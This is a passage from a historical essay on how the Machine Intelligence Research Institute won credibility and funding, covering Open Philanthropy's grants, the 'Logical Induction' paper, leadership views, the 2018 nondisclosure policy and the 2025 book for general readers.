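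Open Philanthropy's staff had first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists seemed to ignore the arguments, which was the worry about endorsements that Karnofsky had raised in 2011 and 2012. The open letter largely settled that worry about the subject, but not about the institute. The institute still had some influence through personal contact, and Open Philanthropy lists its meetings with the institute's staff from 2011 to 2014. Muehlhauser was working for GiveWell by the time the report came out, and the report recommended his collection of objections and replies. Karnofsky's organisation had therefore come to trust the institute's former director before it gave the institute any money.

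Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, for $500,000. Its technical advisers had reviewed some of MIRI's best recent papers and were not impressed. Open Philanthropy summarized the work as comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It gave the money anyway, partly because it was unsure of this assessment and partly because MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did. Although the reviewed papers were mathematical ones from after the 2013 turn, the episode is strong evidence that publishing had not by itself won Karnofsky over. The grant did not immediately increase other donations either. That autumn, MIRI wrote in *MIRI update and fundraising case* that donors were giving less than usual, and its fundraiser ended about $160,000 short of its target.

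In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed the paper "Logical Induction" very positively. The paper describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities work like market prices, and the method ensures that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against them. Open Philanthropy also felt freer to give more because it was funding other AI safety groups by then, so a large grant would look less like a special endorsement.

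The grant was worth $1.25 million a year, almost as much as the institute had spent in 2012. This is the clearest case of a paper earning the institute credibility with a funder. The paper came from the line of research MIRI had chosen over more introductory papers, and one expert's opinion of it, rather than a journal's reputation, persuaded Open Philanthropy. A further grant of $7.7 million over two years, made in 2020, followed the advice of a committee on effective altruism rather than a new review of MIRI's papers.

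### Later judgements by the institute's people

When Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, he wrote, under the name So8res, that he expected his biggest change to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He said he had opportunities that Muehlhauser had not had, and that Muehlhauser would probably have moved in the same direction. This was a few months after the open letter, when academics had become much easier to approach.

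Yudkowsky was more sceptical about seeking respect first. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argued that people too often think someone needs recognised status before attempting something important. He was writing about ambition in general, not the papers, but the argument fits his preference for doing the research over persuading people to admire it.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, because some might help people build dangerous AI and because researchers could work faster without having to explain everything. The staff had given Karnofsky the first reason in 2011, when he asked about patents. An organisation that still depended on journals for its reputation could hardly have adopted this policy, but by then MIRI had large donors who trusted it.

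In January 2024 MIRI changed course again, towards policy and communication with the public, because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. A reader who commented on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change and called MIRI one of the most prestigious organisations in its field, but wondered whether staff probably hired for technical ability would be good at outreach. The comment appeared on a forum for effective altruists, where MIRI had long been well known, so it is weak evidence of the institute's standing elsewhere.

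Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist whom Russell had recommended to GiveWell in 2014. Karnofsky had found this sort of endorser missing in 2012. But by 2025 AI risk had been in the news for more than two years, and it was much easier to ask a famous economist to take it seriously than when the institute was writing its chapters for Springer.
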